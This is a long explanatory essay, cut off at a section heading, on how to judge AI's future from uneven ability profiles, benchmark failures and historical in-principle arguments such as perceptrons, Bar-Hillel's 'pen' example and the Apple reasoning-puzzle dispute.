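# Judging a technology's future from uneven abilities and narrow failures

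## What an uneven ability profile is and why it is hard to read

An ability profile is a list of how well a system does on each of many kinds of task, usually in comparison with people. New technologies tend to have uneven profiles. A machine may outdo most people at some tasks while failing at others that look easier, which makes it hard to judge how far the technology will go. Observers often mistake a narrow failure for a lasting limit of the technology, or a narrow success for general ability. The problem is older than computers, but most of the recent evidence comes from artificial intelligence (AI), especially large language models. These are programs trained on vast amounts of writing to predict the next piece of text, and they now handle images as well.

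GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in 2026, is a current example of an uneven profile. ARC-AGI-3 tests players in unfamiliar turn-based environments, where they have to explore and work out the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model used fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of levels. But the model is unreliable at answering simple questions about pictures. *Humanity's First Exam*, by Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026), presents 544 elementary questions, and the visual ones typically take a person about a minute. One shows some coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in families of four close variants, and the score is an estimate of how often a model would get all four right four times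 over. GPT-6 Astra scored 73.9% on the families that test vision.

The word "fails" needs some care here. On a single attempt GPT-6 Astra answered 96.8% of all the questions correctly, while the human raters got 90.8% of the questions they saw. The raters answered each question only once, so nobody knows how a person would do over sixteen attempts. Someone who slipped at random 9.2% of the time would get through all sixteen only about one time in five. What sets the models apart is where their mistakes fall. People were most accurate on the visual questions and least accurate on the mathematical ones; the models had the reverse order. Across 19 finer categories the rank correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64, where −1 would be a perfect reversal. Models almost always solved the logical deductions, which people found hardest, and did badly at counting objects, which people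 found easy. (The human figures for this comparison include questions that the team later dropped, so only the ordering is comparable.)

### Jaggedness

Researchers call this kind of unevenness jaggedness. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) defines it relative to the human pattern of strengths and weaknesses. A model counts as smooth if it has the same pattern as people, even if it is worse than them by the same margin at everything. The paper builds a model's profile by taking its score on each task, subtracting the human average and dividing by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely human scores spread. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, scored 1.99 standard deviations above the human average on a mathematics competition and 1.02 below it on a set of visual puzzles. The jaggedness index summarises how far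 apart such scores are in a single number.

The shape of a profile depends on which tasks it includes. Morris and colleagues discuss psychologists' schemes with ten to twenty broad abilities and catalogues of job skills that run to about 14,000 entries. A short list can hide a severe weakness within a decent average score, but a long list is hard to fill in and even harder to read.

The phrase "jagged frontier" goes back to a 2023 experiment that Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, Ethan Mollick and colleagues ran with management consultants. In *Taking Jaggedness Seriously* (2025), the policy researcher Helen Toner credits Mollick with the term and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy with popularising it. The phrase describes how, if you draw a line through tasks that seem about equally hard to a person, the boundary of what the AI can do zigzags across that line. The roboticist Hans Moravec had made the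 same kind of observation in 1988, when he noted that high-level reasoning took computers relatively little computation compared with low-level perception. This is now called Moravec's paradox.

Jaggedness misleads people because they learned to judge ability by judging other people. In the essay *The spiky mathematical intelligence of LLMs*, a mathematics teacher describes models that solve problems people need years of study to approach, yet make mistakes in basic logic. Students rarely do this, because they reach advanced mathematics by absorbing the foundations so thoroughly that a simple misstep feels wrong. So when a student makes an elementary error, a teacher can reasonably doubt the advanced work too. The same inference is unsound for a language model, which can solve advanced problems without that grounding in the basics.

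### What can lie behind a failure or a success

When a system fails at a task, the failure may be a limit, meaning that further work on the same kind of technology will not remove it. For example, no improvement in rigging will move a sailing ship through still water in a dead calm. The claim that a failure is a limit covers every future version of the technology, so no single test can establish it, but one genuine success by a later version would refute it.

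A lag is a failure that continued progress will fix, but later than it fixed others. SimpleBench, a test of over 200 multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, many of them trick questions, has a human baseline of 83.7%, based on nine people. SimpleBench reported that this beat every model tested, including the top one, Claude Fable, at 81.9%, but has since struck out the claim. The visual weakness in *Humanity's First Exam* seems to be shrinking too. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 90.2% on the vision families, where its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, scored 73.9%, though with about 50 families the margins of error are wide.

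The abilities where AI lags need not all catch up at the same time. Toner thinks AI may stay uneven for a good while, and she says explicitly that this is consistent with AI eventually getting better than people at most or all things. For years, every new model could have some glaring weakness without any of those weaknesses limiting what AI can eventually do.

A test artefact is a failure or success caused by how a test was set up rather than by the ability it was meant to measure. The best-known example is counting the letter "r" in "strawberry", which language models long had difficulty doing. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, explain that a model receives text in chunks, for instance "str", "aw" and "berry", so it has no direct access to the letters. They liken the failure to a problem of perception, not of thought. Whether it counts as an artefact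 depends on what the tester wanted to know. The question is a bad test of whether a model can count, but the failure is real for a user who needs letters counted.

A system's success at a task can also have more than one explanation. The first that comes to mind is general ability, which would presumably let the system do similar tasks, but it may have only a narrow skill that doesn't extend beyond the task. Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, sets out to train a small language model on nothing but solutions to the 15 puzzle, the game of sliding numbered tiles into order. The model's vocabulary has only 17 symbols, one for each tile, one for the empty square and a full stop for a finished puzzle. Predicting the next symbol amounts to choosing the next move. However well such a model plays, nobody could mistake its success for skill at anything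 else, because it can't express anything else. The limits of commercial models' skills are much harder to see, because developers have trained these models on a bit of nearly everything.

A success can also be misleading. A model may do well on a test because the questions, or close copies of them, were in the data it learned from, which is called contamination. Grzankowski and colleagues describe a student who does well on a tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance when another instructor sets the test, perhaps because the tutor reused questions and the student memorised the answers. To guard against contamination, Kelly and colleagues released only 112 of their questions and kept the other 432 private.

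Luck also makes an ability profile hard to read, because language models give different answers to the same question on different attempts, and a single good answer may be a lucky one. Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, trails GPT-6.2 Astra in *Humanity's First Exam* by 6.6 percentage points when one attempt counts, and by 29.4 points when all sixteen attempts at a family have to be right.

### Competence and performance

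Psychologists and linguists distinguish competence, what someone can do, from performance, what they actually did. *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) adapts the distinction to machines. It defines performance as how closely a system's behaviour on a task matches the standard for success, and competence as the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student who cheats can perform well without competence, and a competent student who panics in the exam can perform badly. Millière and Rathkopf complain that AI researchers apply the distinction almost entirely one way, doubting that success shows competence much more readily than they doubt that failure shows a lack of it.

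They name three kinds of auxiliary factor, which are things outside the competence under test that can still impair performance. One is an extra demand in the task. In 2024, Hu and Frank tested whether models track grammar, using pairs such as "every child has studied" and "every child have studied". They asked the model which sentence was better English and, separately, compared the probabilities it assigned to the two sentences without asking it anything. Comparing probabilities often gave better results. The question required the model to judge grammar as well as be sensitive to it, and those are separate skills.

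A model can also fail a test item because it has too little computation when it answers. Geiping and colleagues built an experimental model in 2025 that can refine its internal state for as many rounds as the tester allows before it answers. One test item described someone who put glow sticks in mason jars to make lamps, and had to get larger jars because something was too big. The model had to fill in what was too big. With few rounds it favoured "jars", but with more rounds the same model settled on "glow sticks" for the same question.

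*Humanity's First Exam* provides a larger example. On low reasoning effort, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon got every attempt right in 55.1% of the mathematical and symbolic families; on high effort, the figure was 97.5%. The low score on those questions was mostly due to too little reasoning. On the vision families, the same change raised the figure only from 66.8% to 69.9%, so a shortage of written reasoning is not the main thing limiting the model there.

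The remaining factor is interference between mechanisms inside the system. Nanda and colleagues studied small networks learning modular addition, in which totals wrap round like the hours on a clock. A network could already contain a general method that worked, but answers it had memorised earlier in training still disrupted its results on new problems. Its performance caught up with this method only after further training had removed the memorised answers.

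Something similar may happen in large models. In 8% of the wrong attempts in *Humanity's First Exam*, the model solved the familiar version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise. For example, it gave the textbook answer to a riddle after the question-writers had changed a key condition. Memorisation, which inflates scores when a test repeats old questions, would be causing the errors here. But this is a guess based only on behaviour, because Kelly and colleagues had another AI model sort the errors by reading the answers, and did not look inside the models that gave them. People make the same kind of mistake. Many answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark. Grzankowski and colleagues discuss this and similar illusions, and point out that such lapses are poor grounds for saying that the ability is missing altogether.

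Elicitation is the work of getting a system to perform at its best through instructions, tools, time and computing power. It can change the result of a comparison. In 2022, Lakretz and colleagues found that people did better than language models at deeply nested sentences. Lampinen noticed that the people had received instructions, training and feedback while the models had received none, and gave the models a few worked examples. The models then did as well as people or better. Elicitation also includes the software that testers put around a model. ARC Prize notes that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with software that let it keep its earlier reasoning from one request to the next.

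The distinction between competence and performance can be abused. An enthusiast can blame every failure on imperfect conditions, so that no failure ever counts. Millière and Rathkopf's treatment of the grammar case suggests requiring that the supposed factor demonstrably lower performance and be conceptually separate from the ability in question. Someone who blames the prompt, for example, should be able to produce a prompt that works. For many purposes, though, competence is irrelevant. A company that wants invoices read correctly cares about what the system does on an ordinary day.

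Repeated testing can partly show whether a model lacks an ability or has it but applies it unreliably. A model that lacked an ability outright should fail most of the questions that require it. The twelve best models in *Humanity's First Exam* usually failed on fewer. Of the families in which a model made any mistake, between 61% and 85% (depending on the model) had mistakes on just one of the four variants, with the other three right on every attempt. That looks like competence with gaps in performance. The gaps are not pure chance, though. In one family about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models tested went wrong on the same variant, so something about that question makes models from different companies fail. Identifying the cause would take a different sort of experiment.

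### How much one failure should change a belief

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief given evidence, can be used to calculate how much a failure should change a belief. The calculation compares how likely the failure was under each explanation. The figures that follow are invented for illustration.

An observer starts with a 30% belief that some weakness is a limit, which leaves 70% for a lag or a test artefact. If it is a limit, a test will show a failure 95% of the time, allowing a little for flukes. If it is not, a quick and careless test will still show a failure 60% of the time. Now the observer sees one failure:

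P(limit, given a failure) = (0.30 × 0.95) / (0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.60) = 0.285 / 0.705 ≈ 0.40

In a thousand such cases, 300 would be limits, and 285 of those would produce failures. The other 700 would produce 420 failures. Most failures would still come from cases that are not limits, so seeing one raises the observer's belief in a limit from 30% to only about 40%.

Careful elicitation lowers the 60%. If testers try better instructions, more time and the right tools, a system without a limit might fail only 10% of the time. The 420 misleading failures then shrink to 70, and a failure raises the belief that the system has a limit to 0.285 / 0.355, or about 80%. The failure is stronger evidence than before because it is less likely to have another cause. Repeating the careless test would not have the same effect, because whatever spoiled the first attempt would probably spoil the second.

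The 10% is optimistic in one respect. Elicitation removes artefacts, but a system with a true lag will fail a fair test as surely as one with a limit. If lags make up much of the 70%, careful testing can't bring the figure down to 10%, and the observer has to wait and test later versions.

Selection can make a failure worthless as evidence. If someone published the example because the system got it wrong, the observer would have seen a failure whether or not the weakness was a limit. The two likelihoods are then equal, and the belief stays at 30%. Screenshots of AI blunders on social media are mostly evidence of this kind, since somebody will find a blunder if enough people try.

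*Humanity's First Exam* is a partial case. It started from widely shared posts about elementary errors and kept a newly written question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries, so mistakes by those five models are to be expected. The published ranking is better evidence, since 16 of its 18 models came out after question collection had ended and their mistakes played no part in the selection. But the set still leans towards questions that were difficult for the previous generation, so it doesn't show how often a model errs at easy tasks in general.

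The same arithmetic applies to successes. With the careless test, a success would have cut the belief in a limit from 30% to about 5%, a much larger change than the failure caused. This holds only if success was improbable for a system with a limit. Success on a contaminated test, or in a demonstration that a company picked from a hundred attempts, is likely whether or not the system has a limit, so it should not change anyone's belief.

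### Judging by best cases or by worst cases

Observers can agree on every entry in a profile and still disagree about the future. *On Jaggedness* (Coey, 2026) attributes much of this disagreement to which entries they look at. Those who judge AI by its best performances see fast progress, because those performances keep improving. Those who judge it by its worst see slow progress, because every model so far makes basic mistakes on something. For example, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite came last of the 18 models in *Humanity's First Exam*. Given sixteen attempts at a family of questions, it would get at least one right in 98.8% of families and all sixteen right in 18.6%. An enthusiast could accurately report a success from almost every family, and a sceptic could accurately report a failure from about four in five.

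Coey thinks the right standard depends on the use. One correct proof settles a mathematical question however many bad attempts came before it, but a chatbot that helps to bring on a psychosis in one conversation does terrible harm even if all its others were good. He distrusts the worst case as a guide to the future, though people think of it as the cautious standard. By the time the worst ability of a very jagged system reaches human level, its average and best abilities will be far beyond that, so anyone who waits for the worst one will notice the rest late. That seems right about when a technology begins to matter. It does not help someone who wants to know when a system can take over a whole job unsupervised, since that may well depend on its weakest ability.

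## Arguments that a technology cannot do something in principle

Unlike a single failed test, a proof that no machine of a certain kind could ever do a task might establish a limit without anyone having to wait for later versions. Researchers have made several arguments of this sort about computers since 1960, and most are old enough to compare with what later machines did.

### Single-layer neural networks

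The perceptron is an early neural network that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed in the late 1950s to recognise patterns. It makes many small observations of an image, multiplies each by a number called a weight, adds up the results and outputs "yes" if the total is above a threshold. It learns by adjusting the weights. In *Perceptrons* (1969), Minsky and Papert of MIT asked what such a machine could compute with the best possible weights, so their results hold however well anyone trains it.

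The simplest task that defeats a single threshold unit has two inputs, each either on (1) or off (0). The unit should fire when exactly one of them is on, a function known as "exclusive or" or XOR. Call the inputs x₁ and x₂, the weights w₁ and w₂, and the threshold θ. The unit fires when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ > θ, so to get all four cases right it needs:

- neither input on, unit silent: 0 ≤ θ
- only the first on, unit fires: w₁ > θ
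- only the second on, unit fires: w₂ > θ
- both on, unit silent: w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ

Adding the two middle lines gives w₁ + w₂ > 2θ. Since θ is not negative, 2θ ≥ θ, so w₁ + w₂ > θ. That contradicts the last line, so no choice of weights will work.

A second layer solves the problem. Unit A fires when x₁ + x₂ > 0.5, which means at least one input is on, and unit B fires when x₁ + x₂ > 1.5, which means both are. A third unit takes A and B as inputs and fires when A − B > 0.5. Since A − B is 1 when one input is on and 0 when none or both are, the third unit fires only when exactly one input is on.

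Minsky and Papert were more interested in geometry, especially in whether a figure is in one piece. They proved that a perceptron cannot determine this when each of its observations covers only a small patch of the image. Their proof uses figures made of three long parallel lines. At each end, a short stroke joins the middle line to either the top line or the bottom one. If both strokes go up, the bottom line is disconnected, and if both go down, the top line is disconnected. The figure is in one piece only when one stroke goes up and the other goes down.

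When both strokes are up, the figure is disconnected, so the total must be at or below the threshold. Moving either stroke down by itself connects the figure, so it must raise the total past the threshold. Because no patch reaches both ends, moving both strokes down adds both increases, and the total ends up higher still. The machine then classifies a disconnected figure as one piece, for the same reason that a single unit fails at XOR. Larger observations help only if they are huge. On a grid of 100 by 100 points, some would have to take in many hundreds of points each.

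These theorems apply to perceptrons with one layer of adjustable weights and suitably restricted observations, not to networks with more layers. Olazaran's *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (1991) reports that researchers in the 1960s already knew that networks with more layers could compute the functions these perceptrons could not, but had no good method for training them. Minsky and Papert offered only an "intuitive judgement" that the extension to many layers was "sterile", and they called confirming or rejecting it an important research problem. David Block, a colleague of Rosenblatt's, replied that they had mistaken a temporary step for the final design. He also pointed out that people do badly at some of the same tasks, since nobody can see at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd or even number of dots.

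Many readers nevertheless took the book as the end of neural networks. It had shown "something much less than this", as Papert (1988) wrote in *One AI or Many?*. The decline also had other causes. An official at the US Office of Naval Research, which had funded Rosenblatt, told Olazaran that Rosenblatt was failing to attract more money well before the book came out.

*Parallel Distributed Processing* (1986) popularised a way of training networks with several layers. One small network in the book learned XOR after 2,232 training cycles. Papert wondered whether to be impressed that it had learned at all or that it had learned so slowly. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) recounts how networks with many layers went on to drive the main advances in speech recognition, translation and chatbots. The 1969 theorems still hold, but the judgement about further layers, which nobody had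 proved, turned out to be wrong.

### The box in the pen

In January 1954, Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a program that translated some carefully chosen Russian sentences into English, using 250 words and six grammar rules. Léon Dostert, who led the Georgetown side, said machine translation might be a reality in important fields within five years, perhaps three.

The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel thought that computers could not produce high-quality translations without human help. *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960) gives the example of a boy called John who is looking for his toy box and finally finds it: "The box was in the pen." A pen can be a writing tool or an enclosure where small children play. Bar-Hillel claimed that no existing or imaginable program could work out which one was meant.

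Bar-Hillel argued that readers work out which kind of "pen" is meant by knowing roughly how big writing pens, toy boxes and playpens are, which the surrounding words don't tell them. The mathematician Warren Weaver had suggested in 1949 that a machine could settle the meaning of a word by looking at enough words on either side. Bar-Hillel answered that this works for intelligent readers because they bring their own knowledge to the page, and that computers had no such knowledge. His colleagues always asked why someone couldn't just supply it. He replied that the machine would need a universal encyclopedia, which he called "utterly chimerical", since the number of facts people know is in a sense infinite. For example, anyone who knows that a room holds exactly eight chairs also knows that it holds more than five, fewer than nine, and so on.

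If all this is right, a program with only a dictionary, a grammar and the neighbouring words will fail on such sentences. To show that every imaginable program will fail, Bar-Hillel also needed the premise that nobody could ever give a machine the knowledge, and his own example weakens that premise. People infer the endless facts about chairs rather than storing them. He conceded that a machine could conceivably do the same, but objected that nobody had seriously proposed how. That was a fair description of the field in 1960, but it is little evidence that no imaginable program could do it.

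Bar-Hillel's argument was much better as practical advice. He admitted that he had no idea how often such sentences occur, but said that as long as they sometimes do, translation of professional quality will need a human editor. He also warned against assuming that a program is nearly finished when it has done 80% of the work, because the rest would take many times the effort. In 1966 ALPAC, a committee advising the US government, judged machine translation on cost and quality rather than on an argument from principle. It reported that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation, with no useful system in prospect. Most American funding then stopped.

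Nobody wrote the encyclopedia, but language models learn facts about the sizes of things from the text they are trained to predict, which is closer to Weaver's proposal than Bar-Hillel would have thought possible. Today's chatbots read "pen" in his sentence as a playpen, though this is weak evidence because the sentence and its answer have been in print for more than sixty years. Winograd schemas are a better test. In these sentences, working out what a pronoun refers to takes everyday knowledge, as in "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big". *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (Bowman, 2021) reports that on one set of them the language model BERT, from 2018, did slightly worse than chance, while DeBERTa, a 2020 model of very similar design, got 96% right. The sentence about glow sticks and jars that Millière and Rathkopf discuss also depends on relative size, and in that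 case the model needed only more computation.

### Meaning from text alone

The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only to predict text cannot learn meaning. They define text as form, or marks in a certain order, and meaning as a relation between those marks and something outside language, such as objects or what a speaker intends. They conclude that a system given only form can't learn this relation because it has no access to it.

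Bowman's paper is mainly about researchers who understate what language systems can do. He accepts, under some mainstream definitions of "meaning" but not all, that a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning, but he points out that this implies little about behaviour. If a translation system built a rich internal model of the world from text alone and consulted it for every sentence, it would still be translating without meaning under those definitions, however good its translations were. The argument gives no reason to expect failure on any task that takes place entirely in language.

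Bender and Koller use a thought experiment to suggest that a system trained only on text will fail at some tasks. A clever octopus taps an undersea cable between two people stranded on separate islands and learns the patterns in their messages until it can impersonate one of them. Then a bear attacks the other, who asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus, which has never come across a stick or a bear, can't help. This may well be right about an octopus that has seen only two people's small talk. But applying the conclusion to other systems requires assuming that the patterns in text don't extend to such cases. How far they extend depends on how much text there is and what a system can extract from it, not on how meaning is defined.

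Some researchers cited Bender and Koller's argument that form alone cannot teach meaning as if it were settled. Bowman gives the example of Jang and Lukasiewicz, who cited it this way and then proposed a new technique for training language models. Models trained with the technique still learned from form alone, so the argument, if correct, would apply to them too.

The argument also doesn't cover systems that train on more than text. Bowman mentions models that learn from language and images together, and the leading commercial models now accept images as input. Someone could reply that pixels are just more form, but that would be a new argument about perception, which would need its own premises.

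### Answering in one pass

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a type of neural network that processes a text and produces the next token (a word or piece of a word) in one pass through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer works on the whole text at once, which makes transformers fast, but the number of layers doesn't grow with the problem. If every step in a problem depends on the result of the one before, a long enough problem will have more steps than the model has layers.

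Suppose a ball is under one of five cups and someone then swaps the cups many times. A person can follow the ball one swap at a time. The computer scientists William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved results which imply that no transformer can do this in one pass for series of swaps of every length. The proof assumes that the model's arithmetic has limited precision and that some step-by-step problems cannot be solved in a fixed number of parallel steps. The second assumption is a conjecture from complexity theory that is widely believed but unproved.

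A model can get around this limit by writing out intermediate steps. Each token it produces becomes part of the text for the next pass, so later passes can use earlier results. A model that writes down where the ball is after every swap has to handle only one swap at a time. Merrill and Sabharwal showed that the benefit depends on how the number of written steps grows with the problem's length. If it grows only with the logarithm of the length, writing hardly helps. If it grows in proportion to the length, a transformer can follow the cups. If it can grow as any fixed power of the length, a slightly idealised transformer can solve every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in time that grows the same way.

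These positive results show that suitable weights exist, but leave open whether training will find them. The evidence on this is encouraging. Millière and Rathkopf report that telling a model to "think step by step" substantially improves its answers, and that studies of models' internals have found that they use the intermediate steps to produce the final one. Developers have since trained models specifically to reason at length before answering. Geiping's experimental model gets around the one-pass limit differently, by running some of its layers repeatedly without writing anything. The limit still matters to anyone who needs an immediate answer, since the extra steps take time and cost money.

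### The first-step fallacy

An opposite kind of argument from principle holds that early success is no evidence of progress towards the goal. Mitchell traces the name "first-step fallacy" to Bar-Hillel and its best-known use to the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus. Dreyfus applied it to the assumption that AI has been inching along a continuum since the first programs, so that any improvement counts as progress towards intelligence. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

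The argument is strongest as a point about evidence. People tend to solve the easy parts of a problem first, so a project that will eventually fail can still have a run of early successes. If those successes are equally likely whether or not the approach can reach the goal, then by Bayes' rule they should not change anyone's belief about whether it can. Dreyfus also had reasons to suspect that it could not. The early programs did well in areas such as logic and draughts, where the rules are explicit and the program can treat everything relevant as given. A conversation requires a sense of what matters in the situation, and he saw no way to get from success in those areas to that ability.

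In a scathing memo, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, Papert (1968) replied that Dreyfus treated the failure of one method as proof that the problem was unsolvable. Many readers of *Perceptrons* would make much the same mistake a year later. Papert also accused Dreyfus of ignoring quantity. If the small computers of the 1950s had failed for lack of capacity, that left open what a machine with a million times as much would do. Dreyfus also treated whether computers could play chess as a yes-or-no question, when some already played it to some degree and one had beaten him while his paper was in press.

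I think both men were partly right, if "right" is the word for an argument that leaves the answer open.

An early success doesn't prove that a method will reach its goal, but it can be some evidence that it will. When a monkey climbs a tree to get closer to the moon, its method has a visible limit, the top of the tree. But each time a method works on harder and more varied tasks that its builders did not have in mind, a dead end becomes less likely. Mitchell lists systems whose successes people had called first steps, including Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, and GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020. Deep Blue's skill never extended beyond chess, while GPT-3's successors, which are still first trained to predict text, now write software and prove theorems. The first-step fallacy applied equally to both announcements, so nobody could have used it to tell which system had more room to grow.

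In *What Computers Can't Do*, Dreyfus (1972) allowed that someone might build an artificial agent with a body, out of components sufficiently like those of a human being. He limited his doubt to digital computers. Yet much of his case was against programs that apply explicit rules to separate facts. Builders have since moved from such programs to neural networks, which still run on digital computers, but nobody writes out rules for them about what is relevant in a conversation.

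### How easily builders can get outside a proof

A proof applies only to the class of systems it defines, so its value as a forecast depends on how easily builders can move outside that class. A user can get around the one-pass limit by changing the instructions. Getting around the perceptron theorem took much longer. The design that escapes it was known from the start, but the book that popularised a way to train that design came out 17 years after *Perceptrons*. Someone who used the theorem in 1969 to predict that neural networks would disappoint would have been right about the next decade but wrong about the long term.

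Some limits on computers have been proved. Papert mentions that no computer can have a procedure that decides every question in the predicate calculus, a standard system of formal logic. This applies to all programs on all computers, present and future. But people have no such procedure either, as he adds, so the result doesn't identify anything that people can do and machines can't. Bar-Hillel and Dreyfus wanted a limit that would apply to every digital computer but not to people, and neither had a proof of the premise his argument relied on.

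## Experiments that take a failure apart

Researchers can rarely prove why a failure occurs, so they usually have to find the cause by experiment. They change one thing about a task, such as the length of the answer or the tools allowed, and see whether the failure goes away. The most disputed recent example involves a few puzzles simple enough for children.

In June 2025, a team at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which tested reasoning models. These are language models trained to write out long working, or "thinking", before they answer. The team found that the models' accuracy fell to zero once a puzzle passed a certain size. They suggested that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning", which would make the failure a limit of those approaches.

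### Four puzzles that can grow

The team chose puzzles because it distrusted mathematics benchmarks. Models had done worse on a 2025 competition than on the 2024 one, although people had done better on the newer one, so the older questions may have leaked into training data. With puzzles, the team could increase the size without changing the rules and use a simulator to check every move.

In Tower of Hanoi, a stack of disks sits on one of three pegs with the largest at the bottom. The player moves the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. In Checker Jumping, red and blue pieces sit in a row with one gap between the two colours, which have to change places by sliding forward or jumping. In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too.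 In Blocks World, the player restacks lettered blocks into a given order.

The main comparison used Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking switched on and off, and two DeepSeek models: R1, a thinking model, and V3, a non-thinking one. Each model made 25 attempts at every puzzle size and could write up to 64,000 tokens. The non-thinking models did as well or better on small puzzles, with fewer tokens, but the thinking models did better on medium ones. Every model scored zero on large puzzles. In Tower of Hanoi, the thinking models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks.

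The models thought more as the puzzle grew, but near the point of collapse they began to think less, although they had plenty of tokens left. The drop was largest in OpenAI's o3-mini and milder in Claude. Shojaee and colleagues took this as a sign that extra thinking helps only up to a point. The technology news site The Decoder quotes Lawrence Chan, of the AI evaluation organisation METR, who thinks instead that models recognise when they are unlikely to get thousands of moves right by hand and look for another way, which would be good judgement. Token counts alone aren't enough to show which explanation is right.

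### A joke that people took seriously

The best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), argued that the collapse came mostly from the design of the experiments. Anthropic's model Claude Opus wrote most of it. According to The Decoder, Lawsen explained after the paper went viral that it was a joke full of errors. In a post quoted in *Bluesky Thread* (Kellogg, 2025), he recalled a researcher telling him that conference reviewers regularly see submissions of about this quality. He had meant the paper as obvious satire, but it looked like ordinary work, and he realised he had "messed up".

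Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, dismissed the reply as an error-ridden joke in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*. Other researchers kept citing it as a normal critique, for instance in *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025). The reply's origin is a good reason to check all of its claims, but some of them are correct.

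### The length of the answer

To move the largest disk in Tower of Hanoi, the player has to move all the others out of the way and then back on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the minimum number of moves and adds one, so n disks need at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Eight disks need 255 moves, ten need 1,023 and fifteen need 32,767. Lawsen assumes ten tokens per move, so a model limited to 64,000 tokens could list the solution for 12 disks, but 15 disks would take about 330,000 tokens.

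The objection holds for the largest puzzles, and the revised version of the Apple paper leaves out those with more than 12 disks. But the objection doesn't explain a collapse at eight disks. *BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests that accounts for models' output limits, puts the list of moves for eight disks at about 3,060 tokens, not counting the thinking.

Lawsen's fallback argument is that models stop early because they expect to run out of output space. One model, asked for a long solution, wrote, "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here." But stopping early doesn't make the moves already listed wrong, and with eight disks, Shojaee and colleagues typically found the first wrong move at around move 40 or 50 of the 255.

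A team at the Spanish National Research Council tested the objection in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025). They repeatedly asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for only the next few moves from the puzzle's current position, so no single answer had to be long. In ten trials per setting, the model still failed consistently from about eight disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, with trouble starting at four disks. They mostly made legal moves but shuffled disks back and forth without getting closer to a solution.

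### Asking for a program

Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. Their programs were nearly always correct and took under 5,000 tokens, though he notes in a footnote that he ran too few trials for firm statistics. On this view, the models can work out how to solve the puzzle and fail only at writing out the moves.

A model that writes a program for Tower of Hanoi may be recalling it, since such programs are a standard textbook exercise. Shojaee and colleagues give this as a reason for not allowing tools. They compare the demand for tools to a student's complaint about doing integrals by hand when software could do them. The teacher already has the answers and wants to see whether the student understands. Chan asks why anyone should judge the language model by itself when the products people use can run code. The two positions answer different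 questions, because a company that wants a puzzle solved can use the program, while someone asking whether a model can follow a long chain of steps without losing track learns little from it.

The Apple team and its critics roughly agree on where the failure lies, but disagree about whether it counts as a failure of reasoning. When the Apple team put an algorithm for Tower of Hanoi in the prompt, the models did no better and still failed at about the same puzzle size. If a model has the method and still fails, it has trouble carrying the method out, which is roughly what the critics say too.

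The team reports the same result for Checker Jumping, but the evidence is weaker. The "algorithm" in that prompt is a search procedure in which the model tries each possible move and goes back when it gets stuck. The model still has to do nearly all the work of finding the solution.

### River crossings with no solution

The third objection is correct. The original experiments included River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat for three, which have no solution. A boat that holds k people can get n pairs across only if k is at least 4 or n is at most 2k − 1, so a boat for three can carry at most five pairs across. The Apple team had therefore marked models wrong for not solving impossible puzzles. In its revised paper, the team includes only puzzles with fewer than six pairs and notes that the models mostly failed at three pairs anyway, even though that puzzle can be solved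 in 11 moves.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested only solvable puzzles. Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably got 100 pairs across in a boat for four, which takes about 200 crossings. Despite the many crossings, a boat for four makes the puzzle easy, because two pairs can cross and one pair can bring the boat back, repeating this until everyone is over. Nobody is separated from their own agent, so no crossing breaks the rules. The model had the most trouble with only five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences work.

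The more important result from the same tests is that Gemini 2.5 Pro had little difficulty with a boat for two, the size the Apple team used for its puzzles with two and three pairs. So a failure that looked basic in some 2025 models was largely absent from another model of the same year. Each setting had only ten trials, but one model's success is enough to rule out a limit shared by all language models.

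Lawsen makes a smaller point about Blocks World. The prompt he quotes required the shortest sequence of moves, but the simulator accepted any valid sequence. Finding the shortest one is much harder, and a model that followed the prompt may have been trying to do that. The prompt in the revised paper drops this requirement.

### How small errors add up

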